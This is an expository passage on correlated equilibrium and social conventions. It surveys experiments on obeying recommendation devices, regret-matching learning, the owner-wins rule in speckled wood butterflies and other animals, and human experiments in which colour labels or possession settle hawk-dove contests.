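Students should have earned more with the good device than with the coin toss, but they earned slightly less. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) chose payoffs that made a public coin toss and Aumann's device with three equally likely results worth the same average of 14. Each player got 14 if both yielded and 2 if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 11 and the other got 17. The researchers assigned 48 subjects to each device for 20 rounds.

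Subjects obeyed a recommendation to yield 88 per cent of the time when it came from the public coin and 75 per cent of the time when it came from the private device. For recommendations to hold firm, the rates were 69 and 65 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The loss from disobeying probably explains this pattern. With the public coin, a player told to yield knows that the other player has been told to hold firm, and would lose 9 by disobeying. With the private device, the expected loss is only 3. A player told to hold firm would lose 3 by disobeying in both cases.

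The 75 per cent figure is also weak evidence of obedience. Players in the mixed equilibrium of this game yield 75 per cent of the time without any recommendation, and Bone and colleagues ran no version without recommendations for comparison. Yielding was attractive in itself because it guaranteed a payoff of at least 11. The response to being told to hold firm is clearer evidence that people used the private device. They did so 65 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in the mixed equilibrium.

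People also find a coin toss easier to design. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked subjects to choose how often a device would make each recommendation to robots that obeyed only when it was in their interest. Subjects earned more the higher the worse-off robot's payoff, but earned nothing if the robots would disobey any recommendation. They had five attempts at each game. In a game where the best device is a fair coin, 79 per cent found it. In two versions of chicken, over 90 per cent designed a device that the robots would obey, but only 18 and 30 per cent found the best one. Subjects at first told both robots to yield too often, and by the end generally did so less often than they could have. Because the robots behaved predictably, the difficulty here came from the reasoning rather than from a lack of trust.

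A public signal still needs an obvious meaning. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, studied a game in which two players got nothing unless they chose the same action. One action gave 9 to the first player and 3 to the second, and the other action reversed these payoffs. A computer tossed a coin and announced either the name of an action or one of two meaningless symbols. With changing partners, players matched 91 per cent of the time when they heard the name of an action, 58 per cent when they saw a symbol and 55 per cent with no announcement. One of the nine groups that saw symbols had learned to coordinate perfectly by the last ten rounds, but most had not.

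With a fixed partner, the announcements made little difference. Pairs matched between 86 and 92 per cent of the time whether they heard names, saw symbols or got no announcement, and many took turns getting the 9. Turn-taking gives each side the same average payoff as the coin, and a pair needs only to remember who won last time.

### Recommendations that leave one side far behind

A fair coin gives both sides the same chance but can still leave one with much more than the other. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested whether this inequality affects obedience in six games. In each, a player who obeyed the unfavourable recommendation got a smaller prize than the other player. If that player refused, both got nothing. The prizes ranged from 13 and 7 to 13 and 1.

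A player who cares only about money should accept any positive n. The researchers' model adds a dislike of being behind. Each unit of the gap between the prizes feels like a loss of α units, where α varies from person to person. In the simplest case, a player obeys only if n is greater than α(M − n). With prizes of 13 and 7, anyone whose α is below 7/6 should obey. With prizes of 13 and 1, α must be below 1/12, so many more people should refuse.

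The subjects behaved as the model predicted. They disobeyed unfavourable recommendations more often as the payoff gap widened and as refusing cost less, but they nearly always followed favourable ones. They evidently understood the advice, and some gave up money to avoid earning less than the other player. Anbarcı and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Kurz and colleagues, in which giving one player a better chance of the favourable recommendation had little effect on obedience.

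Refusing to yield in these games left both sides equally badly off, which made it attractive to people who dislike being behind. A fight that injures only the loser leaves the two sides unequal, so the finding applies best to contests in which a clash harms both sides about equally.

### Learning without a signal

Most conventions have no mediator, so it matters whether people can reach a correlated equilibrium by playing repeatedly. Hart and Mas‐Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that players who follow a rule called regret matching will reach one in the long run. To use the rule, a player needs to know only their own payoffs and everyone's past moves.

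After each round, the player looks at every round in which they chose the action they just played. They calculate how much more the other action would have earned them in those rounds if the opponent had made the same choices, and divide the total by the number of all the rounds played so far. If the result is positive, it is the player's regret, and they switch actions in the next round with a probability proportional to it. If it isn't positive, they repeat the same action.

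Suppose each player gets 500 if both yield and 100 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 200 and the other gets 600. After ten rounds, one player has yielded six times, including in the last round, and the opponent also yielded in five of those six. The player earned 2,700 in those six rounds and would have earned 3,100 by holding firm. The regret is this difference of 400 divided by the ten rounds played, or 40. If the rule divides regret by 600 to get a probability, the player switches to holding firm with probability 1/15.

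This calculation is the obedience condition with past frequencies in place of the mediator's probabilities. If neither player has regret, the record of play satisfies every condition for a correlated equilibrium. The players' choices become correlated because both respond to the same history. However, the theorem guarantees only that the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, and does not identify which one.

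Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, tested the idea on 274 subjects, about half of whom played chicken with the payoffs just given. Subjects played eight matches of 50 rounds, keeping the same partner within each match, with no recommendations and no way to communicate. On their screens, some saw what they would have earned by choosing differently in past rounds, as regret matching requires. Others saw only the average they had actually earned from each action. Some subjects in each group also saw their own payoff table and their partner's past choices and payoffs. In the last 30 rounds of each match, the results were as follows:

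| What subjects saw | Neither yielded | One yielded | Both yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other action would have earned | 7% | 85% | 7% |
| What each action had earned | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| What the other action would have earned, plus partner's play | 17% | 26% | 58% |
| What each action had earned, plus partner's play | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Subjects in the first group mostly settled into one-sided play, in which one partner got 600 and the other 200 round after round. Regret explains this, because yielding earns 100 more against a partner who usually holds firm, and holding firm earns 100 more against one who usually yields. If one player happens to hold firm for several early rounds while the other yields, neither regrets their choices, and each further round strengthens the pattern. This is an example of lock-in, where whoever gains an early advantage keeps it.

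Pairs settled on both yielding more often when they saw more of each other's play. Friedman and colleagues call this collusion. It isn't a correlated equilibrium of a single round, since either player could get 600 instead of 500 by holding firm. But a player who will meet the same partner dozens of times has reason to worry about how the partner would respond. Collusion was also fairly common among subjects who saw only the average earned from each action. While both keep yielding, the average from yielding rises towards 500, and the screen doesn't show that holding firm would now bring 600.

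Correlated equilibrium therefore predicted play in chicken well only when subjects saw information about regret and little else. In that case, the ordinary Nash equilibria in which one side yields predicted play just as well. Correlated equilibrium did better in a second game, which has three actions and no equilibrium without randomizing, and in which players get nothing if their choices match. Subjects avoided matching more often than they would have by randomizing independently, even though they received no signal.

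The theorem also concerns the very long run. In a 20,000-round simulation of the second game, after play settled, one player's regret did not turn positive until around round 4,500, and the other's not until around round 10,000. Parties who meet a few dozen times are likely to stay with whatever pattern they find first.

### What small stakes can show

Duffy and Feltovich paid students a dollar a point for one round chosen at random from each set of 20. A student whom the good device told to yield would therefore have lost only about two and a half cents, on average, by disobeying it when the other student obeyed. No student could leave with less than the show-up fee, whereas the loser of a fight in the hawk-dove game ends up worse off than before.

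The experiments are still good evidence about what makes one device work better than another, because the researchers changed the device and kept the stakes and the kind of subject the same. They can't show how often drivers or pilots would obey. Bone and colleagues' results suggest that people obey more when they stand to lose more by disobeying, but a more valuable prize also makes holding firm more tempting. Students who have just heard the rules read aloud and taken a quiz can also be surer than most strangers that the other side understands the signal.

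Obedience may not be higher in larger and more varied samples. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) gave 2,600 people in an online experiment recommendations designed to maximize their group's welfare. The recommendations did no better than giving people full information, even when individual and group interests coincided, because people did not follow them often enough. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) found greater obedience to advice on which road to take. Participants saw how earlier participants had rated the recommendations. They also saw travel time forecasts, calculated on the assumption that more people would obey when the rating was higher. In the long run, their choices closely matched the advice.

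## The owner-wins rule in butterflies and other animals

Animals have no mediator to tell them the rules, but natural selection can establish a convention if animals that follow it leave more offspring than those that don't. Biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that does better than any rare alternative once nearly every animal in a population uses it. The best-known candidate is the owner-wins rule, or bourgeois strategy. An animal that follows it fights for a territory it holds and gives way when it finds a territory occupied.

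### Two rules that pass the same test

Suppose again that V = 50 and C = 100, and that every animal is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the other half. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, give the payoffs algebraically for four strategies: hawk, dove, the owner-wins rule and its reverse, the intruder-wins rule. With these values, the average payoffs are as follows:

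| Payoff to | Against hawks | Against doves | Against owner-wins | Against intruder-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Owner-wins | −12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Intruder-wins | −12.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 25 |

Ownership settles these contests just as the coin toss did. Followers of the owner-wins rule average 25 against each other, while a hawk or a dove averages only 12.5 against them, so neither can spread. An animal that follows the reverse rule does worst of all, because it gives up half the value of its own territory to intruders that would have retreated and attacks owners that fight back.

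The intruder-wins rule is equally stable, as "blue fights, red yields" was for players with labels. If a population contains followers of both rules, those who follow the more common one get a higher average payoff. When a share s of the population follows one rule, its followers average 25s and the others average 25(1 − s). The payoffs therefore don't determine which rule a population ends up with.

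The conditions for evolutionary stability rule out randomizing once each animal can tell which role it has. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) gives two conditions. No rare mutant may earn more against the population than ordinary members do, and if a mutant earns the same, it must do worse against other mutants than an ordinary member would. When animals can't tell the roles apart, a population in which everyone fights half the time is stable because of the second condition. A mutant that always fights earns 12.5 against the population, as ordinary members do, but it earns −25 against another such mutant, while an ordinary member would average −12.5.

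Now suppose that every contest has one owner and one intruder, and a mutant always fights as an owner but otherwise behaves like the rest. It still earns as much as the others, but because an owner never meets another owner, two mutants never use their extra aggression against each other. The second condition therefore fails, and the mutant can spread by chance. In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980, Selten (1988) proved more generally that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure, which means that it prescribes one definite action in each role. This holds even if the animals have incomplete information about each other's roles.

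*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* connects Selten's model to Aumann's. When roles don't affect the payoffs, the evolutionarily stable strategies produce exactly the correlated equilibria that treat both sides alike and in which disobeying an instruction always lowers a party's payoff. Ownership then serves the same purpose as the coin. The mixed equilibrium doesn't qualify, because a party loses nothing by switching actions. In Aumann's game of chicken, the device with three equally likely results qualifies, but the one with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 doesn't, because a player told to yield would do equally well by disobeying.

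### Speckled woods in patches of sunlight

The speckled wood butterfly became the standard example of the owner-wins rule. In the summer of 1976 the zoologist Nick Davies watched the males in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, he recalled that he didn't yet know Maynard Smith and Parker's paper. Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and waited for females, following the light as it moved, while others patrolled the canopy. When a male came down into an occupied sunspot, he and the owner spiralled upward together, and the intruder left within seconds.

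Davies first caught owners in a net and kept them there. In every case a male from the canopy settled in the vacant sunspot and began to defend it, so the spiral flights had evidently been keeping rivals out. When he then released the original owner, to his surprise the newcomer always won, even if it had held the sunspot for only a minute or two and the original owner had held it for hours. A lasting difference in strength couldn't explain why a male that had won as owner lost after a few minutes away.

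In five cases Davies also slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot without the first noticing. When the two met, they fought far more fiercely than usual, as the theory predicts when both contestants take themselves for the owner. Occasional confusion about who owns the spot causes fights without undermining the rule, just as occasionally misreading the coin would if contests were settled by a coin toss.

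The sunspots also changed owners often enough for most canopy males to get one eventually, and Davies compared them to seats on a bus, so an intruder gave up little by leaving. This turnover matters because, as the biologist Alan Grafen argued, animals that are always in the losing role have no incentive to respect a rule.

Theorists treated the study as a case of an arbitrary asymmetry settling a contest, but its main result may have been an effect of keeping males in a net. Davies had tested whether captivity weakened the males by releasing some onto empty sunspots, which they quickly reoccupied. But a male that had cooled in the net might be able to do that and still lose to a warm rival. Other researchers later proposed that the hotter male wins. Davies thought this unlikely because the canopy males had been in warm sunshine too.

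Field observations without a net gave the opposite result. According to Leimar and McNamara, when a speckled wood left its sunspot for a while and another male moved in, the first owner typically won it back after an aerial contest. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, credits this finding to 1983 work by Per-Olof Wickman and Christer Wiklund and to later experiments by Darrell Kemp and Wiklund.

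In that later series, reported in *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) used two populations of speckled woods that differed physically. They concluded that residency was not an arbitrary cue in this species and ruled out body temperature as the reason residents won. Residents usually won because naturally more aggressive males tended to become residents, and each victory made the next more likely. A former owner could retake his sunspot from a new occupant because he still had this advantage, whereas under the owner-wins rule he should have yielded.

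Davies later doubted his first interpretation. He told Sridhar that ownership usually goes with a real difference in fighting ability, and that his butterflies had settled their contests quickly because sunspots were plentiful. Even so, *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* (2017) still lists butterflies among the animals that retreat from a resident regardless of its strength.

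### What a sunspot is worth

In the hawk-dove game, V is the difference in value between having the territory and not having it. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) measured something close to this in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*. They released two male speckled woods at the same time into a large outdoor cage with one big sunspot and many small flecks of light. After at least three contests, one male had taken over the sunspot, and the two never switched roles after that. Neither body mass nor age predicted which male would win. They then released a virgin female.

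Residents mated in 82 of the 127 trials and non-residents in the other 45. Females rejected the two kinds of male about equally often, so the advantage came from the location. Of the 54 matings in which the male had found the female in the large sunspot, 48 went to residents. Outside it, residents got 14 matings and non-residents 17. Overall, a male without a sunspot had about half a resident's chance of mating, which Bergman and colleagues suggest may help explain why males don't fight to the death over one. The ratio may differ in the wild, because the cage always held one resident and one rival, while the number of patrolling males in a wood rises later in the season.

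The same group later tested whether a male's experience of a site affects how hard he fights for it. They let two males settle who was dominant, then removed the winner and left the loser in possession of the sunspot for half an hour. Some losers repeatedly encountered a female during that time and others did not. When the original winner was brought back, the males that had encountered a female persisted longer and were more likely to win. Both groups had held the sunspot equally long, so under a pure owner-wins rule they should have done equally well. Leimar and McNamara see the result as broadly consistent with a contest of persistence in which males value the prize differently.

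Experience doesn't fully explain who wins either. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) reports that among male speckled woods that had never been in a territorial contest, the more active and exploratory ones were more likely to win, while age, body shape and boldness made little difference. This fits Kemp and Wiklund's suggestion that males differ in behaviour before any of them owns a territory.

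### Why owners usually win

Owners may win in so many species because they are better fighters. Holding a site can give an advantage, as when an animal defends a burrow from inside. Earlier fights can also leave stronger animals in possession of sites. Kokko and colleagues modelled a population in which half of all animals are born strong and a strong animal always beats a weak one. In one example, 94 per cent of owners were strong at equilibrium, compared with 48 per cent of animals without territories. If owners and intruders from these two groups met at random, the owner would win about 73 per cent of fights. That is above the two-thirds threshold in the running example, so these owners would have no reason to give way. An intruder that knew only that its opponent was the owner would have good reason to expect it to be stronger.

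Sorting can also make owners win nearly every contest without an owner-wins rule. Kemp (2000), in *Contest behavior in territorial male butterflies*, studied marked males of another species and found that residents won 99 per cent of contests. The winners were also older than the losers, though not reliably larger. If older males win their first contests and then stay put, residents will be older than their challengers in almost every later contest, and will win.

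Owners may also fight harder because the site is worth more to them. An animal that has explored a territory and settled its boundaries with the neighbours would have to do both again elsewhere if it left. In 1982 the zoologist John Krebs removed great tits from their territories, let other birds move in for various lengths of time and then released the original owners. The longer the newcomers had been there, the harder they were to dislodge. A convention that depended only on who was there first would not produce such a gradual change. Davies thought speckled woods might differ from birds because a sunspot moves across the forest floor all day, so a male can't build up knowledge of one place.

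Strength and motivation can both affect who wins a contest. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, varied the relative size and residency of tawny dragons, a territorial lizard. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected which lizard won, but residency best predicted which one started the fight. Leimar and McNamara conclude that, across species, owners probably win mainly because they are better fighters or value winning more.

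It is also unclear what an intruding butterfly would lose by staying, because butterflies have no teeth, claws or horns. But Maynard Smith and Parker's theory doesn't require injury. They analysed contests with and without it, including those in which the animal that persists longer wins and both are worse off the longer the contest lasts. The owner-wins rule is stable in these contests if an owner would persist so long that outlasting it would harm an intruder more than gaining the territory would benefit it. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, point out that animals following such a rule would normally never show how they behave in a real fight. Yet the rule is stable only if that behaviour would do an opponent enough damage.

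Takeuchi doubts that butterfly contests are contests in this sense. He finds no evidence that a male can impose a significant cost on an opponent that refuses to join in, or that males can reliably tell another male from a female in flight. On his account, each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female, and the first to judge this too unlikely flies away. This would explain why the traits of successful males vary so much. In Takeuchi's survey, owners were larger than intruders in seven species and smaller in one, and studies of seven species found no difference. But males do make contact in a few species. Males of one South American butterfly grab each other and fall to the ground in a tenth of their contests, and there the larger male tends to win. If Takeuchi is right about the other species, the speckled wood was not a good test of the owner-wins rule, whichever male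 won.

Kokko and colleagues object to the general conclusion that conventions play no part. Finding that owners are stronger doesn't prove that strength settles the contest, because a convention can exist even where stronger animals have become the owners. Researchers also tend to record who wins a fight, whereas the theory concerns who is willing to start one. If intruders always attack but owners are stronger, owners will win most fights even though no intruder respects ownership. Kokko and colleagues interpret Kemp and Wiklund's results this way, because fights in those experiments always began at once.

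Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Intruders that respect owners leave without a fight, so a researcher who counts only fights will miss them. In a study of fighting in the Mozambique mouthbrooder, a cichlid fish, George Turner left out the encounters in which the intruder retreated without fighting, 95 per cent of the total. But not every retreat shows respect for the owner, because some animals that leave may never have meant to challenge anyone.

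### Why the reverse rule is so rare

Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat. If owner and intruder were merely labels, this reverse rule should be about as common as the owner-wins rule. One of the two species is *Oecobius civitas*, a social spider, though other biologists have questioned this example. The other is the goldeye, a freshwater fish that researchers observed in captivity. Kokko and colleagues' survey covers about 90 species, from sea urchins to elephant seals, and in roughly a fifth of its entries, including the speckled wood, ownership had no effect on who won.

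A slight difference in value may be enough to determine whether the owner-wins or intruder-wins rule evolves. Suppose a territory is worth 52 to its owner and 48 to an intruder, and that animals ignore their roles and fight half the time. An owner then averages 14 by fighting and 13 by giving way, while an intruder averages 11 by fighting and 12 by giving way. Mutants that fight as owners and yield as intruders therefore do better than the rest, and mutants that do the opposite do worse. The intruder-wins rule would still be stable if everyone already followed it, but a population starting from this point would not reach it. Maynard Smith and Parker proved the same result for contests of persistence. The difference in value could therefore explain which rule a species follows, even if it is too small to explain why any particular animal gives up.

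Maynard Smith offered another explanation, known as infinite regress. An animal that takes a territory under the intruder-wins rule becomes its owner, and must then give it up to the next intruder. If animals spent all their time displacing one another, they would have none left for breeding. The simple hawk-dove game leaves this out because the value of a territory in it is fixed, however often the owner changes.

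Kokko and colleagues modeled what happens when that value can change. Owners breed until they die or lose their territories, and their offspring start out without territories. An animal without a territory, called a floater, can wait for an owner to die or challenge a living one. If both fight, the loser may be killed. The number of floaters, the death rates and the waiting time for a vacancy all depend on how often the animals fight.

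The intruder-wins rule can persist despite infinite regress. When owners are constantly displaced, an owner gains less by keeping a territory, but it also loses less by leaving, since it can soon take another. This makes a dangerous fight less worthwhile, so the owner has a reason to keep yielding. In the model, the intruder-wins rule was stable wherever complete respect for owners was stable.

The rules differ in how a population can reach them. Suppose that each floater inspects ten occupied territories in the time it takes an owner to produce one offspring, that half the fights kill the loser, and that owners and floaters otherwise die at the same rate of 0.5 in that time. Without fights, the model's equations give one floater per territory, and a floater finds vacancies at a rate of 0.5. If everyone always fights, there is one floater for every eleven territories, and the rate is 8. Frequent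 fighting therefore gives a floater more reason to wait for a vacancy. It also gives an owner more reason to defend its territory, because a territory with few challengers is worth more.

Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random sets of death rates, fighting risks and search speeds, each time starting from a population in which everyone fought. The population evolved towards complete or partial respect for owners in 592 runs, stayed as it was in 398, and reached the intruder-wins rule in only 10. In those 10 runs, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters, which seems unlikely in nature. These proportions depend on the ranges from which the researchers drew the values, so they can't be used to predict how many species should respect ownership, but they show that the intruder-wins rule can be stable and still be very hard to reach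 from a population of fighters.

Under partial respect, owners always defend but intruders sometimes challenge them. In one example, intruders challenged in about 40 per cent of encounters when there were no differences in strength, and in 23 per cent with the differences described above. Differences in strength thus reinforced a respect for ownership that would have evolved without them. Partial respect also avoids Grafen's puzzle about why, under complete respect, an animal would intrude at all if it always retreats. *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) develops a related model in which animals move between the roles of owner and intruder and fights can be fatal.

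The starting point matters in other models as well. In the simulations of *Punish the thief* (2017), the first owners did not defend their property. When intruders couldn't respond to how aggressive an owner seemed, ownership evolved only if fighting did very little harm, because otherwise owners gave up defending. When intruders could evolve to avoid aggressive owners, even a moderate tendency to do so made defence worthwhile, and theft became rare even where fights were very harmful. In the hawk-dove game, the harm from fighting supports the owner-wins rule once animals expect the rule, but in these simulations it kept the rule from getting started until owners could deter thieves without fighting.

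## How groups of people turn labels and possession into conventions

People can arrive at a convention much faster than natural selection can, by noticing which actions work well and copying those who do well. Suppose the players of the hawk-dove game with V = 50 and C = 100 wear labels, half of them red and half blue. At first the colours don't affect how anyone plays, and everyone plays hawk about half the time.

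Reds might then, by chance, fight in 60 per cent of their meetings with blues, while blues fight in only 40 per cent. A red averages 20 by fighting a blue and 15 by yielding, while a blue averages 5 by fighting a red and 10 by yielding. As players notice this, reds fight more often and blues less, which widens the difference. Once reds fight 80 per cent of the time and blues 20 per cent, a red averages 15 more by fighting, and a blue averages 15 more by yielding. The process ends when every red fights and every blue yields. A split of 51 to 49 would also start it, but more slowly. If blues had happened to fight more at the start, blues would have ended up fighting and reds yielding.

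Two reds who meet can't use colour to decide who yields, so they continue to fight half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium.

### Beliefs about meaningless events

Gintis compares a social norm to a choreographer who gives everyone matching instructions, and argues that a shared culture supplies the common prior in Aumann's theory. Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, asked how such norms could arise in a population that starts without any. In their model, a norm combines a prescription (what its holder does on observing some event) with a description (what the holder expects the other party to do). The events themselves do not affect anyone's payoff. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania news release about the model, Akçay imagines a cyclist who reaches a junction and sees a cat instead of a traffic light. The cyclist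 may decide that a black cat means "stop", or that another cyclist will stop on seeing it.

Suppose that whenever two cyclists meet, exactly one of them sees a cat. There are four ways to respond to seeing or not seeing it, and a cyclist can expect any of the same four from the other, which makes 16 possible norms. People in the model follow a prescription only if it is their best choice given the description. With the payoffs of the hawk-dove game, four norms pass this test:

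| What the holder does | What the holder expects of the other | Average payoff if both hold the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Yields on seeing the cat, otherwise fights | The same | 25 |
| Fights on seeing the cat, otherwise yields | The same | 25 |
| Always fights | Always yields | −25 |
| Always yields | Always fights | 25 |

Someone who believes that others always yield is right to always fight, but the belief becomes false as soon as others share it and fight too. People who always yield get 25 from each other, but anyone who fights them gets 50. The two norms that depend on the cat, however, correctly describe everyone who holds them, and Morsky and Akçay call such norms consistent. They assumed that people imitate the beliefs of those who do well, and proved that only a consistent norm can be evolutionarily stable.

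*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restated the model for programs that learn from rewards. It examined a family of chicken games that includes Aumann's example with every payoff halved, and a signal that sometimes told both players to stop. Four strategies competed: following the signal, doing the opposite, always going, and randomizing as in the mixed equilibrium. When the signal told both players to stop in half of all meetings, following it took over from almost any starting mixture. When it did so in only a fifth of meetings, doing the opposite also took over from a substantial share of starting mixtures. Players who do the opposite both go whenever the signal tells both to stop, so they do better when that instruction is rare. A population in the mixed equilibrium left it after a change of about one part in a thousand.

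Puelma Touzel also points out that the population's own behaviour can replace an outside signal like the cat, if players base their choices on what a pair did in the previous round. But his analysis assumes that the learners have already picked out which signal to watch, and for people, picking one out may be the harder step. In the experiment by Duffy, Lai and Lim, most groups never agreed on what two meaningless symbols stood for.

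### One group or two

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested whether people would split into fighters and yielders without seeing any labels. Players got nothing if both fought and 9 each if both yielded. If only one fought, that player got 15 and the other got 3. This is the hawk-dove game with V = 12 and C = 18, plus 3 added to every payoff, so each player fights two thirds of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

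The researchers ran eight sessions, nearly all with 12 people, and each session lasted twenty periods of two minutes. Subjects could switch between fighting and yielding at any time, and continuously earned the average payoff of their current choice against all their opponents. In ten periods, everyone played against everyone else. In the other ten, the computer divided the subjects into two halves, and each person played only against the other half. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but subjects never learned which one was in use.

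When everyone played everyone, about two thirds of subjects fought, as the theory predicts. When the computer divided them into two halves, one half became mostly fighters and the other mostly yielders. By the end of a period, the shares who fought differed by 60 percentage points between the halves. The same halves differed by 23 points when everyone played everyone, which is about what chance would produce. Total earnings at the end of a period rose from 55 to 77 per cent of the maximum because there were fewer fights. Inequality also rose. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone earns the same, reached 27.5 per cent. Subjects could not have planned this outcome, since they didn't know whether there were two groups. They only had to learn which action earned more against the people they faced.

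The split was never complete. In the divided periods, fighting rose sharply in the first seconds and then declined, a pattern that Oprea and colleagues interpret as short-lived vendettas.

Once one half of a group had come out on top, it tended to stay there, a pattern known as lock-in, but a large enough disturbance could undo it. The researchers could test this because the computer chose everyone's first action at random at the start of each period. When the draw put the fighting rate of the half previously on top above two thirds and the other half's below it, the same half stayed on top about 90 per cent of the time. When the draw reversed these positions, either half was about equally likely to come out on top. When both rates fell on the same side of two thirds, the earlier pattern usually returned.

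### Red and blue cards

Visible labels can produce the same split in a group whose members all play one another. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, recruited 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, for sessions of 16 to 26. In 24 of the 32 sessions, an instructor shuffled red and blue cards in front of everyone, and each person drew one and kept that colour throughout. Players faced changing opponents over 32 rounds of a hawk-dove game (V = 2 and C = 6, in Australian dollars), and in every round they saw their opponent's colour and how often each colour had fought so far.

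They also played 32 rounds of a second game with an added third action, which the researchers called cooperation but labeled only with a number for the players. Two cooperators got 3 each, the highest combined payoff in the game. But a player who fought a cooperator got 4, and the cooperator lost 1, so cooperation was not part of any equilibrium.

In 16 of the sessions with colours, players began with the hawk-dove game. A colour convention formed in 15 of them, after about 16 rounds on average. It favoured blue in nine sessions and red in six, as one would expect if the colours were arbitrary. These conventions were strong tendencies rather than strict rules. Over all 32 rounds in the 15 sessions, players with the favoured colour fought in 62 per cent of their meetings with players of the other colour, who fought in 26 per cent.

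In the remaining eight sessions with colours, players could cooperate from the start, and a colour convention formed in only one. When the researchers removed that option, conventions appeared in four of the eight. Having an outcome that was good for both sides and treated them alike seems to have kept players from relying on colour, although Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis note that it may only have slowed the formation of conventions.

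Once a convention had formed, adding the cooperative option did not dislodge it. The same colour stayed ahead in all 15 sessions. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis looked at the last 11 rounds of the game with cooperation in every session where colour had come to matter in it:

| Who met | Both fought | One fought, one yielded | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two favoured players | 51% | 9% | 4% |
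| Two disadvantaged players | 2% | 4% | 90% |
| One of each | 8% | 81% | 0.5% |
| Any two players, in sessions without a convention | 22% | 6% | 8% |

The disadvantaged players cooperated with each other almost every time, although each could have earned more by fighting a cooperator. They earned 62 per cent of their session total this way, compared with 6 per cent for the favoured players. In the second game, their average earnings almost caught up with those of the favoured players, at about 70 cents a round compared with 77.

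Habit alone doesn't explain the difference. Before each choice, players predicted what their opponent would do. Disadvantaged players who expected another disadvantaged player to cooperate did so themselves in 830 of 841 cases, while favoured players who expected another favoured player to cooperate did so in only 20 of 81. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that the convention had changed what players felt entitled to, so that favoured players were no longer satisfied with an equal share. They acknowledge that the disadvantaged players may instead have come to see themselves as a group and asked what would be best for all of them.

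### Colour against possession

Theory treats possession as one more label, but people may not. Fabbri and colleagues put 474 participants, mostly students, into groups of six for 30 rounds of their hawk-dove game with V = 50 and C = 100. They assigned the roles afresh in every round, in one of five ways:

- In the gift version, the computer gave 50 tokens to one player in each pair at random, and the two then contested them.
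- In the labour version, the tokens went to whichever player moved more on-screen sliders into position within a minute.
- In the treasure version, they went to the player who first found and entered a hidden code.
- In the earned-colour version, the winner of the same treasure hunt got only a colour, and nobody held the tokens before the contest.
- In the random-colour version, the computer labelled one player red and the other blue.

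Fabbri and colleagues published curves and regression results instead of percentages. Their simplest regression implies roughly these rates of fighting for a typical participant:

| Version | Owner, or favoured colour | Intruder, or other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 73% | 32% |
| Treasure | 67% | 42% |
| Earned colour | 61% | 31% |
| Gift | 57% | 36% |
| Random colour | 54% | 52% |

If the two players in a pair had chosen independently, about half the pairs in the labour version would have followed the owner-wins rule and fewer than one in ten the reverse. With random colours, each rule would have described about a quarter of the pairs, much as in the mixed equilibrium. The researchers treated whichever colour had done better in a group's first ten rounds as the favoured one. Even so, only one of the 15 random-colour groups showed a clear convention. When players held the tokens, they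 only ever coordinated on the owner-wins rule.

Merit mattered mainly because owners who had earned the tokens fought more often than owners who had received them as a gift. Intruders, who had no tokens, yielded about as readily in either case. They fought more often in the treasure version than in the labour version, but the difference was not clear once the researchers allowed for characteristics such as attitude to risk.

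Random colours failed here, though they had worked in almost every comparable session in Sydney. The most likely reason is that the Sydney players kept the same colour every round. A player who is always blue only has to learn to yield to reds, whereas one whose colour changes every round has to learn to fight as one colour and yield as the other, and can't just repeat whatever worked last time. The Sydney players also saw how often each colour had fought, while Fabbri and colleagues' participants saw only the average for their whole group and the earnings of each role. If the fixed colours explain the difference, an arbitrary label produces a convention most easily when people keep the same label, so that the same people always lose by it.

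### Why possession works better than colour

People often ask more for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it, a pattern known as the endowment effect. Gintis (2007) connected this effect with the owner-wins rule. If giving up an object hurts its holder more than gaining it would please an intruder, the holder will fight harder for it, and the intruder has reason to yield. A group that starts out fighting at random would then move towards the owner-wins rule and away from its reverse, just as it would if a territory were worth slightly more to its owner than to an intruder.

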